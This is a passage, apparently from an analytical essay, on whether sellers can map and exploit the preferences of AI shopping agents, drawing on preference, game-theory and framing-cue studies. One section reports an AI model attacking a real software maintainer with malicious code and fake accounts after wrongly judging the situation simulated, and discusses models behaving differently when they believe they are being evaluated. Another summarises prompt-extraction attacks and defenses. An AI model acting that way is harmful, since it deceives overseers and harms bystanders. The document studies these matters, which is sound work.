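| Recommended one of two entities for a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to recommend a donation (more often for less preferred entities) | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions to win money for an entity | 0.55 and 0.64 for two models; no clear link or a negative one for three |
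| Did web research or hacking exercises to win money for an entity | No detectable effect |

Measured preferences predict behaviour less well as the task gets further from the original question. Recommending one of two entities is nearly the same task as saying which of them the model prefers, so the first row is closer to a test on held-out choices than it looks. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to follow their own preferences.

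The result on refusals is more surprising, because a model's measured preferences also partly predicted how many attempts it took to get any answer at all. If purchasing agents behave the same way, a disfavored seller might lose some sales because the agent declines to proceed and never compares the products.

Correlations can also make an effect look bigger than it is. The model with the correlation of 0.64 answered 89.5% of the reading questions correctly for its favorite entities and 88.9% for its least favorite. The research and hacking exercises included only ten entities per model, too few to rule out an effect that small.

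### Preferred outcomes as rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether preferences affect the quality of more open-ended work. The seven models wrote essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's map in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcome.

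Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect and rules out a large one. Simply asking the model to work hard because the competition was important had a much larger effect, with those pieces winning 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a 61.2% win rate.

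The researchers checked whether they had missed a real effect. None appeared when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays. The models had room to improve, since an appeal for effort had beaten the ordinary prompt, but the preferred rewards did not beat that prompt. The promised outcome did affect the work when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. That writing won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing for which no cause was named. The researchers chose harmful causes that models are generally trained to oppose, without using each model's own measured preferences.

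These results are good evidence that the outcomes a model picks in a forced choice don't act as incentives to do better work. That isn't necessarily a defect, since a good translator works equally well for every client. Slama and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may push it to do well regardless of its preferences, although they also consider that those preferences may be shallow associations with little effect on behavior.

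Neither explanation establishes what a shopping agent would buy, because the agent chooses between watches rather than receiving one as a reward for good work. The same maps predicted choices between options 94.4% of the time. A model could favor watch A in every comparison and still not write a better essay to obtain it.

A seller might still try to use such preferences by promising a donation to a cause the agent ranks highly. The competition experiment suggests that offering the donation in return for a better review would achieve little. The findings on donation advice are more relevant if the donation comes with the watch, because it is then a feature of one of the options. Neither study tested a product with a donation attached, and the principal's instructions could easily outweigh the donation.

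### Asking for a general principle

A seller could ask a copy whether it cares more about price or quality instead of running thousands of comparisons. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested how well such answers predict concrete decisions. They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, then gave the models specific scenarios in which the same principle applied. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, a car could avoid five pedestrians by swerving, but would hit one or two other people.

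They measured the mismatch for each principle as

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in the general question)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings and follows it in half the scenarios, the gap, D, is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, the gap was widest on questions about returning favors (0.62) and narrowest on fairness (0.20).

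These averages are probably too high as measures of inconsistency. D can't be negative, so random variation raises its average. Two sets of ten coin flips differ in their share of heads by about 18 percentage points on average. Some of the questions also don't match their scenarios. One asks whether people generally put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenario then tells the model that it is Peter and has to pick between two women. A model can hold a view about what people generally do and choose differently as Peter without being inconsistent. It can also consistently accept one death to save five people but refuse to accept two deaths.

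The practical result for the seller is much the same. A stated principle doesn't show how the model will apply it. Forced choices between actual watches at actual prices remove the need to infer this, which is one reason to prefer them to a questionnaire. Both models are old enough that the exact figures have little bearing on current agents.

### From questionnaires to games

Concrete choices can also be poor predictors of behavior when the new setting involves another party. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 tests of preference with behavior in three games. Ten of the tests were established ones from economics and psychology, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else, and five were new. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

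Each game lasted one to five rounds, with ten tokens per round and a scripted partner whose rule the model could read.

- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also benefits the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold.
- In the shared-resource game, both players draw on a stock that can collapse if they take too much.

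Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the tests and to each game. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = m × ((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental benefit or cost. The parameters m, q and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The researchers also fitted parameters for the ways a player may fall short of its own goals, such as planning only one step ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random.

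When the models had no instructions about what to value, *a* was roughly one half in the tests, as if a token for the partner were worth as much as a token for oneself. In all three games, *a* was close to zero. These values imply opposite behaviour if, for example, a contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.9. The contributor then loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.9. If equality and the environment don't matter, a player with *a* = 0.5 should contribute every token, and a player with *a* = 0 should contribute none.

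Poor planning doesn't explain the difference. Abels and colleagues looked separately at final rounds, in which there is no future to plan for. All three models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted, in all three games. The models also showed less concern for the environment in the games than in the tests, and almost none in the shared-resource game.

Predictions from one game to another worked better. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 different personas, each with instructions about what to value. They fitted the function and the decision errors to one game, then used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that used the persona's instructions and assumed perfect play. The fitted model predicted the chosen move more accurately than the benchmark in 15 of 18 combinations of model, source game and target game,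 and fell modestly short in the other three. It also gave better probabilities for the possible moves in all 18.

However, assuming perfect play is a rather weak benchmark, because a fitted model can beat it just by accounting for how often a language model makes mistakes. Predictions of overall results, such as how much each side earned, were less reliable, and predictions from the shared-resource game to the public goods game were worse than the benchmark for all three models. Fitted weights could also vary widely between games. For a persona told to value only the environment, the average fitted environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.879 in the public goods game, but 0.423 in the shared-resource game.

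The three games also resemble one another more than any of them resembles a transaction in a shop, since they all use the same tokens, the same kinds of outcome and a partner who hides nothing. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so their results don't show how much of the agreement would remain if the wording changed.

Even so, the comparison is another reason for the seller to watch copies in a mock shop or practice negotiation rather than give them a questionnaire about spending.

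### When a model takes a question for a test

A copy may also choose differently because it recognizes that nothing is at stake. It may take a bare question with two lettered options for an exam but treat a shop with a checkout page as a job. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recognized the questions as research, with unclear effects on the results. Abels and colleagues borrowed well-known tests, so models may have read about how generous people answer them. But the public goods game is also well known, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

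The clearest recent case of a mismatch between judgment and conduct comes from a different field, cybersecurity. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no harm.

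Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

A seller who asks a copy whether it would accept an offer could run into the same problem, because the copy is only judging a purchase and its answer may not match what the agent does when it buys. The incident shows that such a gap can occur, but a hacking exercise is very different from buying a watch, so it doesn't show how common the gap is among shopping agents.

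Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, which complicates the idea that a model behaves one way in tests and another way in reality. A live shopping agent could make the same mistake about a real shop. If the tested copy and the live agent both believe they are in a test, that belief won't make their choices differ, but if only one of them believes it, the copy's choices become a worse predictor of the live agent's.

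It is also hard for an observer to tell how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in the replayed scenario. The models could have improved because they were trained better or because they knew they were being evaluated. A seller who sees a copy of a model turn down a bad deal can't easily tell which of these explains the refusal either.

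### From a copy to a live trade

None of these studies measured the preferences of an offline copy of an agent and then traded with the same agent in deployment. Abels and colleagues came closest to this design. They fitted a model in one setting and used it without adjustment to predict behaviour in another, but both settings were simulations that they controlled.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. The seller would fit the map, record the share of agents it predicts will buy at each of several prices, and then offer the watch to customers' agents at those prices. Comparing the results with a second set of predictions, based only on public information such as rivals' prices, would show how much the map adds. To measure a purchase rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, the seller would need 385 visits at each price. That is the same as the number of queries needed for a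 copy, but each visit has to come from a real customer. The agents would also have different system prompts, budgets and memories, so the map could predict the average purchase rate well but any one agent's choice poorly.

Until someone runs such a test, the simulated settings are the best guide to what a seller can rely on. Broad rankings carry over best. They held when the task changed from forced choices to donation advice, and they stayed highly correlated across the writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues compared. If a copy nearly always prefers a waterproof watch with good reviews to a flimsy one at the same price, a live agent with an ordinary request probably will too. Behavior in one strategic situation also helps predict behavior in a similar one, particularly when the seller records the model's typical mistakes along with its preferences.

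Close rankings and exact prices are much less dependable. Adding a third option that nobody should want can reverse a close choice, and the exchange rates between outcomes typically differed by a factor of about 1.55 between two writing tasks. If the value of a watch's features varied that much between the copy's test and the customer's request, watch A's measured lead of $19 over watch B could be from about $12 to $29 in the live purchase. A seller who charged $19 extra for watch A would lose most of the sales if the lead were $12, and could have charged $10 more per sale if it were $29.

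## Whether unpredictability protects an agent from exploitation

A seller who charges too much because a preference map was wrong loses the sale. This suggests an argument that an agent's sensitivity to context keeps it safe:

1. An exploiter has to predict an agent's choices in order to profit from them.
2. A preference map predicts choices only in the context where the exploiter measured them.
3. The exploiter can't reproduce the context of a live transaction.
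4. So the exploiter can't profit.

In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter similarly argues that people change their preferences once they notice a loss, so a money pump would work only a few times and might earn less than it cost to find.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But preferences measured in one context are still of some use in another, a seller can often copy much of the live context, and many schemes make money without predicting any particular choice.

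### What a map is worth in a new context

As before, an answer is a stable value U plus a shift d and noise e. Here d covers every shift caused by the context, whether or not the agent has good reason for it, because the seller loses the same amount from a wrong prediction either way. Suppose d has standard deviation s_d across contexts, and single answers within one context have standard deviation s_e. The seller tests k contexts with n queries in each and uses the overall average to predict the agent's average answer in a new context.

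The prediction will be wrong by the new context's d, minus the average d of the tested contexts, minus the average noise. If these are independent, their variances add up:

error variance = s_d²(1 + 1/k) + s_e²/(kn)

If the seller can copy the live context exactly, d is the same in the test and the purchase, so it cancels out and the error variance is only s_e²/n.

Suppose s_d is $10, s_e is $5 and the seller can make 100 queries about what an agent would pay for a watch.

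| How the seller uses 100 queries | Typical error for the agent's average answer | Typical error for a single purchase |
|---|---|---|
| All in one context, different from the live one | $14.2 | $15.0 |
| Five in each of 20 contexts | $10.3 | $11.4 |
| One in each of 100 contexts | $10.1 | $11.2 |
| All in an exact copy of the live context | $0.5 | $5.0 |

The last column adds the noise in the live agent's own answer, which testing cannot remove. More queries in the wrong context barely help, since even a million would leave an error of $14.1. Testing more contexts helps, but the error for the average answer never falls below $10. Errors of this size would still be a large improvement for a seller who could otherwise only guess the agent's price to within $50. The premise that a map works only in its original context is therefore too strong.

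The formula assumes that the live context comes from the same population as the tested contexts, and that each test is an independent draw from that population. Twenty paraphrases of a bare question would satisfy neither condition. Suppose every live agent has a system prompt that urges thrift and lowers its prices by $15, and no tested context has a similar prompt. The error with 20 contexts rises from $10.3 to √(105.25 + 225), or $18.2, and asking more bare questions won't reduce it. This is a realistic danger, because the bare question was one of the least typical settings in the experiment with writing tasks.

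### What keeps a live context private

Firms have commercial reasons to hide their system prompts. *PSM* (2025) describes the prompt as the core intellectual property of many AI products, which also gives outsiders a reason to extract it. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret is a poor defense. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model failed against an attacker who adapted to its replies. A separate program that scanned the replies for the secret text prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes defenses that replace the prompt's words with numbers that have the same effect on the model but people can't read.

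But if the shopping agent is a public product, the seller can test it without reading the prompt. The seller can open an account, ask for a watch and see which one the agent picks with the hidden prompt in place. If the agent asks for confirmation before it pays, as ChatGPT Wallet does, the seller can cancel each purchase and repeat the test. Neither the filter nor the unreadable prompt prevents this, because the seller can still see the agent's choices.

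The customer's request and the agent's memory are harder to copy because the seller's account doesn't contain them. The agent reveals some of this information during the purchase, for example when it searches the shop for a waterproof watch under $150. The seller also writes the listing, which is part of the live context.

A calculation illustrates how much this remaining privacy could be worth. Suppose the seller earns $30 on watch A at its usual price, and tests in 20 contexts show that agents would pay an average of $19 more for A than for watch B. As before, this lead varies by $10 between contexts and by $5 between single answers. With no price increase, the seller earns about $29 per visiting agent, because a few agents choose B. The best uniform increase is about $8, which raises earnings to about $32. If the seller could copy each agent's context and set a separate price for each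 agent, earnings would be about $39. The map therefore adds about $3 per visit, and keeping contexts private protects about another $7.

An exploiter also has to turn better information into better offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents modeled those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the two sides' priorities did. This limits an exploiter who leaves the bargaining to a language model, but not a seller who puts the same information into a pricing formula.

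### Randomized prompts and varied agents

A platform could also change the prompt at random for each purchase. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes randomizing how an agent's instructions and outside text fit together, so that attackers can't rely on a fixed layout. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) points out that this doesn't keep the instructions themselves secret. The proposal is meant to stop hostile commands, and protecting an agent's preferences would be a different use.

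For that use, randomizing the prompt hinders the seller only if different prompts lead to different purchases. In the example, the seller then can't predict the next purchase to better than about $10, even with a complete list of the prompts. But two customers who make the same request then get different watches for reasons that have nothing to do with them, and at least one may get a worse watch.

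Natural variety among customers doesn't have that drawback, and it may protect them as a group. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) modeled a scammer who can only partly tell who would fall for a scam. In one example, a single scam worked on every potential victim, and the scammer's most profitable strategy reached 34% of them. When Herley divided the same victims into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, the scammer reached only about 2%, because targeting a small group means wasting more effort on people who won't pay.

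Different requests and memories may similarly divide agents that run on the same model. But if those differences hardly affect a particular weakness, the agents form one large group, and a scheme that works on one will work on most. Herley also notes that scammers need to find many victims before they can learn to recognize them, which is difficult when victims are rare. An exploiter with offline copies can do much of that learning without approaching any customers.

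### Games that reward guessing

In some situations, an exploiter does have to predict the agent's choices. A tax office, for example, audits at random because people who know when it will check can cheat the rest of the time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on a game of this kind. In one version, the model chooses Top or Bottom while an opponent chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs:

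| | Opponent chooses Left | Opponent chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses Top | Model $80, opponent $10 | Model $10, opponent $20 |
| Model chooses Bottom | Model $10, opponent $20 | Model $20, opponent $10 |

In equilibrium, the model chooses Top half the time, which leaves the opponent with an average of $15 whichever side they choose. But the $80 prize makes Top tempting. When the six models could reason first, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers across this version and two others with prizes 10 and 100 times as large. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people chose Top. An opponent who knows this can always choose Right. Against a model that chooses Top 97% of the time, the opponent then earns an average of $19.70 and the model earns $10.30. Each would average $15 if the model chose Top half the time.

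Models can also look random when they aren't. In versions where the best prize was the same for Top and Bottom, Gemma 4 chose Top half the time, but only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. It picked the first action listed in all 1,440 of its answers.

Raising a model's temperature doesn't reliably make its choices less predictable. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 49%, they answered "0" almost every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature made almost no difference. Foster's newer models also failed to follow stated probabilities reliably on their own, but did much better with a tool that supplied random numbers. Most remained exploitable in the game even with the tool, because an agent that randomizes accurately can still choose the wrong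 probabilities.

Foster adds that an opponent could use a weakness learned from one agent against others that run on the same model, which is the opposite of what the protection argument predicts. However, Foster's experiments varied only the order and labels of the actions, the size of the prizes and the model's settings, so they didn't test whether the weakness persists under a different system prompt.

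### Profits without prediction

An exploiter who makes cheap offers doesn't have to know which ones an agent will accept. Suppose each offer costs c and earns a fee F if the agent accepts it, which happens with probability q. The average profit per offer is

profit = qF − c

This is positive whenever q is greater than c/F. Suppose an agent picks one of eight watches at random. A seller who lists one of them for $40 more than it is worth will sell it, on average, on one visit in eight. If each visit costs the seller $1, the average profit is 0.125 × 40 − 1, or $4 per visit. The seller makes this profit even though no one can predict the agent's next choice.

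Herley derived the same threshold for scams. If a failed attempt costs C and a successful one nets G, approaching everyone is profitable when the share of people who would fall for the scam exceeds C/(G + C). The fee F equals G + C, so this threshold equals c/F. If only one person in 100 would fall for it, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so spammers can profit from a far smaller share.

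Randomness can increase the agent's losses. Suppose an exploiter offers a worthless extra for a fee of F, and the agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(F/T)), where T is the amount of randomness in dollars. If T is $5, the exploiter's best fee is about $6.40. The agent accepts 22% of the time, so the exploiter earns $1.39 per offer before costs. Doubling T to $10 doubles both the best fee and the profit. An agent with no randomness would never pay for the extra. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general a buyer whose choices respond weakly to price gives sellers a reason to charge more.

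In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove that a trader running a money pump can extract as much per period in the long run by knowing only how often each price and each purchase occurs as by foreseeing every price and purchase.

A simplified version of their example has two goods. Every day, a coin toss decides which one costs $2 and which costs $1. A customer buys two units of one good and one of the other, choosing at random which to buy two of. Two units of the cheap good and one of the expensive good cost $4, while the reverse costs $5, so the customer spends an average of $4.50 a day. A trader sells the customer whatever they ask for at that day's prices, and restocks every day with two units of the cheap good and one of the expensive good. Over time, the trader buys as much of each good as the customer does and earns an average of 50 cents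 a day. The customer could avoid the loss by always buying two of the cheap good, which would make them entirely predictable.

Uncertainty about each individual purchase doesn't protect the customer, but Lanier and colleagues assume that the overall pattern of prices and purchases stays stable. If the provider updates the model or the platform rewrites its prompt, the trader may have to learn the pattern again. The trader also needs enough stock to cover runs of bad luck.

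### When errors can't be exploited

The kind of error an agent makes can matter more than how predictable the error is. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an agent that sees private information and then chooses from a set of bets offered by an exploiter. The exploiter knows how likely each piece of information is but not which one the agent saw. The paper includes cases where the agent interprets the information at random or where the exploiter doesn't know how the agent interprets it.

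Suppose a watch has a 50% chance of lasting five years. A good review should raise this to 70%, and an equally likely bad review should lower it to 30%. After a good review, the agent sometimes overreacts and puts the chance at 90%. An exploiter can profit without knowing when this will happen by offering a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the watch lasts. The agent buys the ticket only after overreacting, when it is worth 70 cents, and so loses an average of 10 cents per purchase.

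Now suppose the agent underreacts at random, so that its estimate always falls between 50% and the correct figure. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no set of bets can then make it lose money on average. For example, the agent might buy a 45-cent ticket after a bad review, when the ticket is worth only 30 cents. But it will also buy the ticket after every good review, when it is worth 70 cents, and those gains outweigh the losses. The agent is safe because it underreacts, and it would be just as safe if its errors were perfectly predictable.

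*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) describes another way to exploit choices that are individually hard to predict. In the paper, buyers ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket about the result and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 30% chance of paying $2, so it is worth 60 cents on average. About 30% of potential buyers will ask a winner, and the seller makes an average of 40 cents on each ticket they buy. A shopping agent that relied on a single randomly chosen review would have much the same weakness.

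### Schemes that need several successes

Unpredictability is a better defense when an exploiter has to spend money first and then needs several trades to succeed. Suppose a scheme costs $6 to start and earns $10 only if the agent accepts three trades. If the agent accepts each one independently with probability q, the average profit is

profit = 10q³ − 6

The exploiter earns about $2.57 when q is 0.95, loses $0.88 when q is 0.8, and breaks even when q is about 0.84. If the same scheme needed ten trades, q would have to be about 0.95 for the exploiter to break even.

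The exploiter may be able to change the terms. If it pays $2 before each trade instead of $6 at the start, and stops at the first refusal, the expected loss at q = 0.8 becomes an expected profit of 24 cents. If it keeps the original $6 cost but repeats each refused offer once in a fresh session, the chance of success at each step would rise from 80% to 96%. The scheme would then earn $2.85 on average, if repeating an offer is free.

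Refusals caused by context are usually not independent, because the same system prompt and customer request apply to all three trades. Suppose 80% of agents have a context in which they accept every trade, and the other 20% refuse every trade. The acceptance rate at each step is still 80%, but the scheme succeeds with 80% of agents instead of 51%. Repeating an offer won't persuade the agents that refuse, but the exploiter still makes an average profit of $2, whereas independent refusals would have produced a loss.

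The classic money pump is hard to deter in either way, because the exploiter collects a payment at every step. If the candidate in Gustafsson's example had refused the dean's third offer, the dean would still have kept the first two bribes. A Dutch book is easier to disrupt. If an agent buys a rain ticket for 55 cents but refuses the matching no-rain ticket, the exploiter is left with an ordinary bet on the weather. A completely predictable agent can also be safe from a money pump. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, another LessWrong post, describes an agent with cyclic preferences that will swap for free but never pay even a tiny fee.

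Schemes that rarely succeed can also ruin an exploiter with limited funds. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20, and one in 1,000 succeeds and earns $20,000. A scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success.

### The best of a thousand schemes

An exploiter who can easily test schemes will test many and use the one that looks best. That choice favors schemes whose profits were overestimated by chance. Suppose 1,000 schemes all have a true profit of zero, and each profit estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1. The scheme with the highest estimate will appear to earn about $3.20 on average, because the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

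If the schemes really do differ in profitability, the one that appears best is likely to be profitable, though selection will lead the exploiter to expect too much from it. With true profits that also vary around zero by $1, the best of 1,000 will appear to earn about $4.6, and half of that will be real profit.

An offline copy makes it easy to test many schemes, but some that look good will work only offline. Querying the copy again will expose a scheme that looked good only because of sampling noise, but not one that depends on the context of the test. If each scheme's estimate contains an independent context error with a standard deviation of $10, the best of 1,000 worthless schemes will appear to earn about $32, and almost as much every time the exploiter repeats the test in the same context. The exploiter therefore has to try the winner in new contexts, ideally with a few live customers.

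Herley gives the example of an overconfident scammer who overestimates the number of victims tenfold, the gain relative to cost fivefold, and also their own ability to pick out victims. The scammer earns several thousand times less than expected.

### Which schemes unpredictability deters

Whether unpredictability deters an exploiter depends mainly on what the exploiter loses when the agent refuses, and on whether the agent refuses at random or because of something in its context.

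| Scheme | Effect of random variation | Effect of a private context |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap offers to many agents | Weak protection, and may increase losses | Weak, if enough agents still accept |
| A price set for one agent | Some protection | Strong, unless the seller can copy the context |
| Several trades that must all succeed after a large initial cost | Strong, unless the exploiter can repeat offers | Weaker, because one context affects all the trades |
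| A guessing game | Strong, if the agent randomizes with the right probabilities | Some protection, if the context changes the choice |

Deliberate randomness is rarely a good defense for a shopping agent, because it harms the customer even when no one is trying to exploit the agent. If two watches have the same price but watch A is worth $19 more to the customer than watch B, an agent that picks between them at random loses the customer an average of $9.50 in value per purchase. Keeping the customer's request and purchase history private is a better defense, since it makes the agent harder to predict without making its choices worse.

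## Exploiting the presentation instead of the valuation

A seller who can't find out how much a customer's agent values a watch may still know how a sentence in the listing changes that value. The seller can't see the customer's request or the system prompt, but writes the listing, and so can show the live agent the exact sentence that worked on an offline copy. Such framing effects can earn an exploiter money even when the agent's choices within each frame are perfectly consistent.

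### Trading between two frames

Suppose an agent values a watch at $120 in one frame and $100 in another. A trader presents the watch in the first frame and sells it to the agent for $118, then presents it in the second frame and buys it back for $102. Each trade is a $2 gain by the agent's valuation at the time, but the trader ends up with the watch and $16 of the agent's money, and can repeat the process.

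A tester who used only one of these frames would find nothing wrong, and a tester who averaged over both would record a value of $110 with no cycle in it. In the earlier notation, the stable value U is $110, and the frame effect d is +$10 in the first frame and −$10 in the second. If the trader leaves the agent a margin m on each trade, the profit per round is

profit = (U + d₁ − m) − (U + d₂ + m) = d₁ − d₂ − 2m

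Here the gain is 10 + 10 − 4, or $16. U cancels out, so the gain depends on the frames and not on what the watch is worth to the agent. The trader still has to find prices that the agent will accept. If a system prompt that encourages thrift lowers both values by $15, the agent refuses to pay $118, but the trader can sell the watch for $103 and later buy it back for $87, again earning $16.

The scheme works only under fairly demanding conditions. The trader must control the frame in both trades. The agent must be willing to sell as well as buy, which rules out most shopping agents but not one that deals in tickets, used goods or shares. It must also forget or ignore the earlier price, since an agent that knew it had just paid $118 would have reason to refuse $102. Payment and delivery fees must total less than $16 a round.

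To exploit the agent, the frames must also raise the price it accepts when it buys and lower the price it accepts when it sells. People usually err the other way. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) recounts that many experiments have found people ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An agent with that habit might pay at most $100 for the watch and sell it for no less than $120. It would miss some good trades, but nobody could drain its money by buying the watch from it and selling it back.

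### A single overpayment

Most sellers can profit without the second trade. If a flattering description makes an agent value the watch at $120 when it is worth only $100 to the customer, the seller can charge $118 and the customer loses $18. The seller has to control only the listing, and the agent's memory doesn't prevent the loss because the agent never sells the watch back. Each customer loses money only once, but the seller can do the same to every agent that reads the listing.

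A frame can raise a seller's profit without harming the customer. Suppose two sellers offer identical watches for $130, and an agent normally picks each one half the time. A seller who earns $30 per sale then averages $15 per visit. A sentence that makes the agent always pick that seller's watch raises the average to $30, but the rival seller bears the whole loss, because the customer still gets the same watch for the same price. The customer loses only if the seller charges more or supplies a worse watch. To know how much more to charge, the seller has to measure the frame's effect on the agent's choices in dollars.

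### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo developed a way to do this in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026). They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, which they call a cue, to one of the descriptions. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above the other. The cue's price-equivalent (PE) is the premium at which the model picks the product only half the time:

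PE = the smallest premium g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue at premium g. If S(g) is 60% at a 12% premium and 40% at an 18% premium, a straight line between the two points reaches 50% at a premium of 15%, which is the price-equivalent.

The researchers tested each cue on six pairs of products at eight premiums, with 24 queries per combination, for a total of 1,152 trials per cue. They counterbalanced the cue's position and the product that carried it. The full study covered seven models, two product categories and 113,472 trials. GPT-4o received all the cues.

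| Sentence added to the listing | Choice rate at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
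| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

In six of the headphone tests, five of them in the table, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The six cues differed more in strength than those choices suggest, with price-equivalents ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. The claim about 10,000 customers offset about $17 on a $130 product, while the remark about a serial number offset less than $3.

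The last row shows the clearest framing effect, because both sentences report the same return rate. GPT-4o chose the "keep" version less often than it chose a product that was nearly out of stock, but it kept choosing the "keep" version at a far higher premium. This is partly because price affected its choices less under the keep-or-return wording. Each extra percentage point of price lowered the log odds of a choice by only about 0.1 with that wording, compared with about 1.1 when neither product had a cue.

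The popularity claims and expert recommendations may also be real evidence of quality, so part of the $17 may be justified. GPT-4o did respond to relevance, since "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. Rewriting a percentage as a fraction, or a rating out of 5 as one out of 10, had practically no effect.

In the example with a $30 margin, a seller who used the best-seller claim to charge the full price-equivalent of $17 more would earn $47 on half of all visits, an average of $23.50 per visit. Leaving the price alone would earn $30 per visit. A small increase that loses few sales would probably earn the most, so the typical overcharge should be well below the price-equivalent.

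Copies also make it easy to search for stronger cues. For each of five pairs of headphones, Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences on GPT-4o, then measured the best again in new trials to remove the overestimate that comes from picking a winner. The chosen sentences, all expert recommendations, were worth about 22% on average, compared with 9% for a typical sentence from the nine. In a separate test, the effects of cues from different families seemed to simply add together, although six pairs of products are too few to rule out a moderate interaction.

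With identical products and no cue, being listed first also offset a price increase of 1.0% for GPT-4o and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely respond to price, still favored the first product when it cost 80% more. But the platform usually decides the order, so a seller may have to buy this advantage.

### Shopping agents compared with people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested cues on agents that had to use a website. Their software altered the pages of an online shop before the agent saw them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add one of the products to its cart. They combined 50 pairs of products with ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and put each message on the first product, the second or neither. Their experiments covered 17 models and more than 80,000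 trials. Thirty people made the same 1,500 basic choices in a simpler interface.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that an agent or person picks a product. In the last column, both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added message | Added message, products matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
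| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
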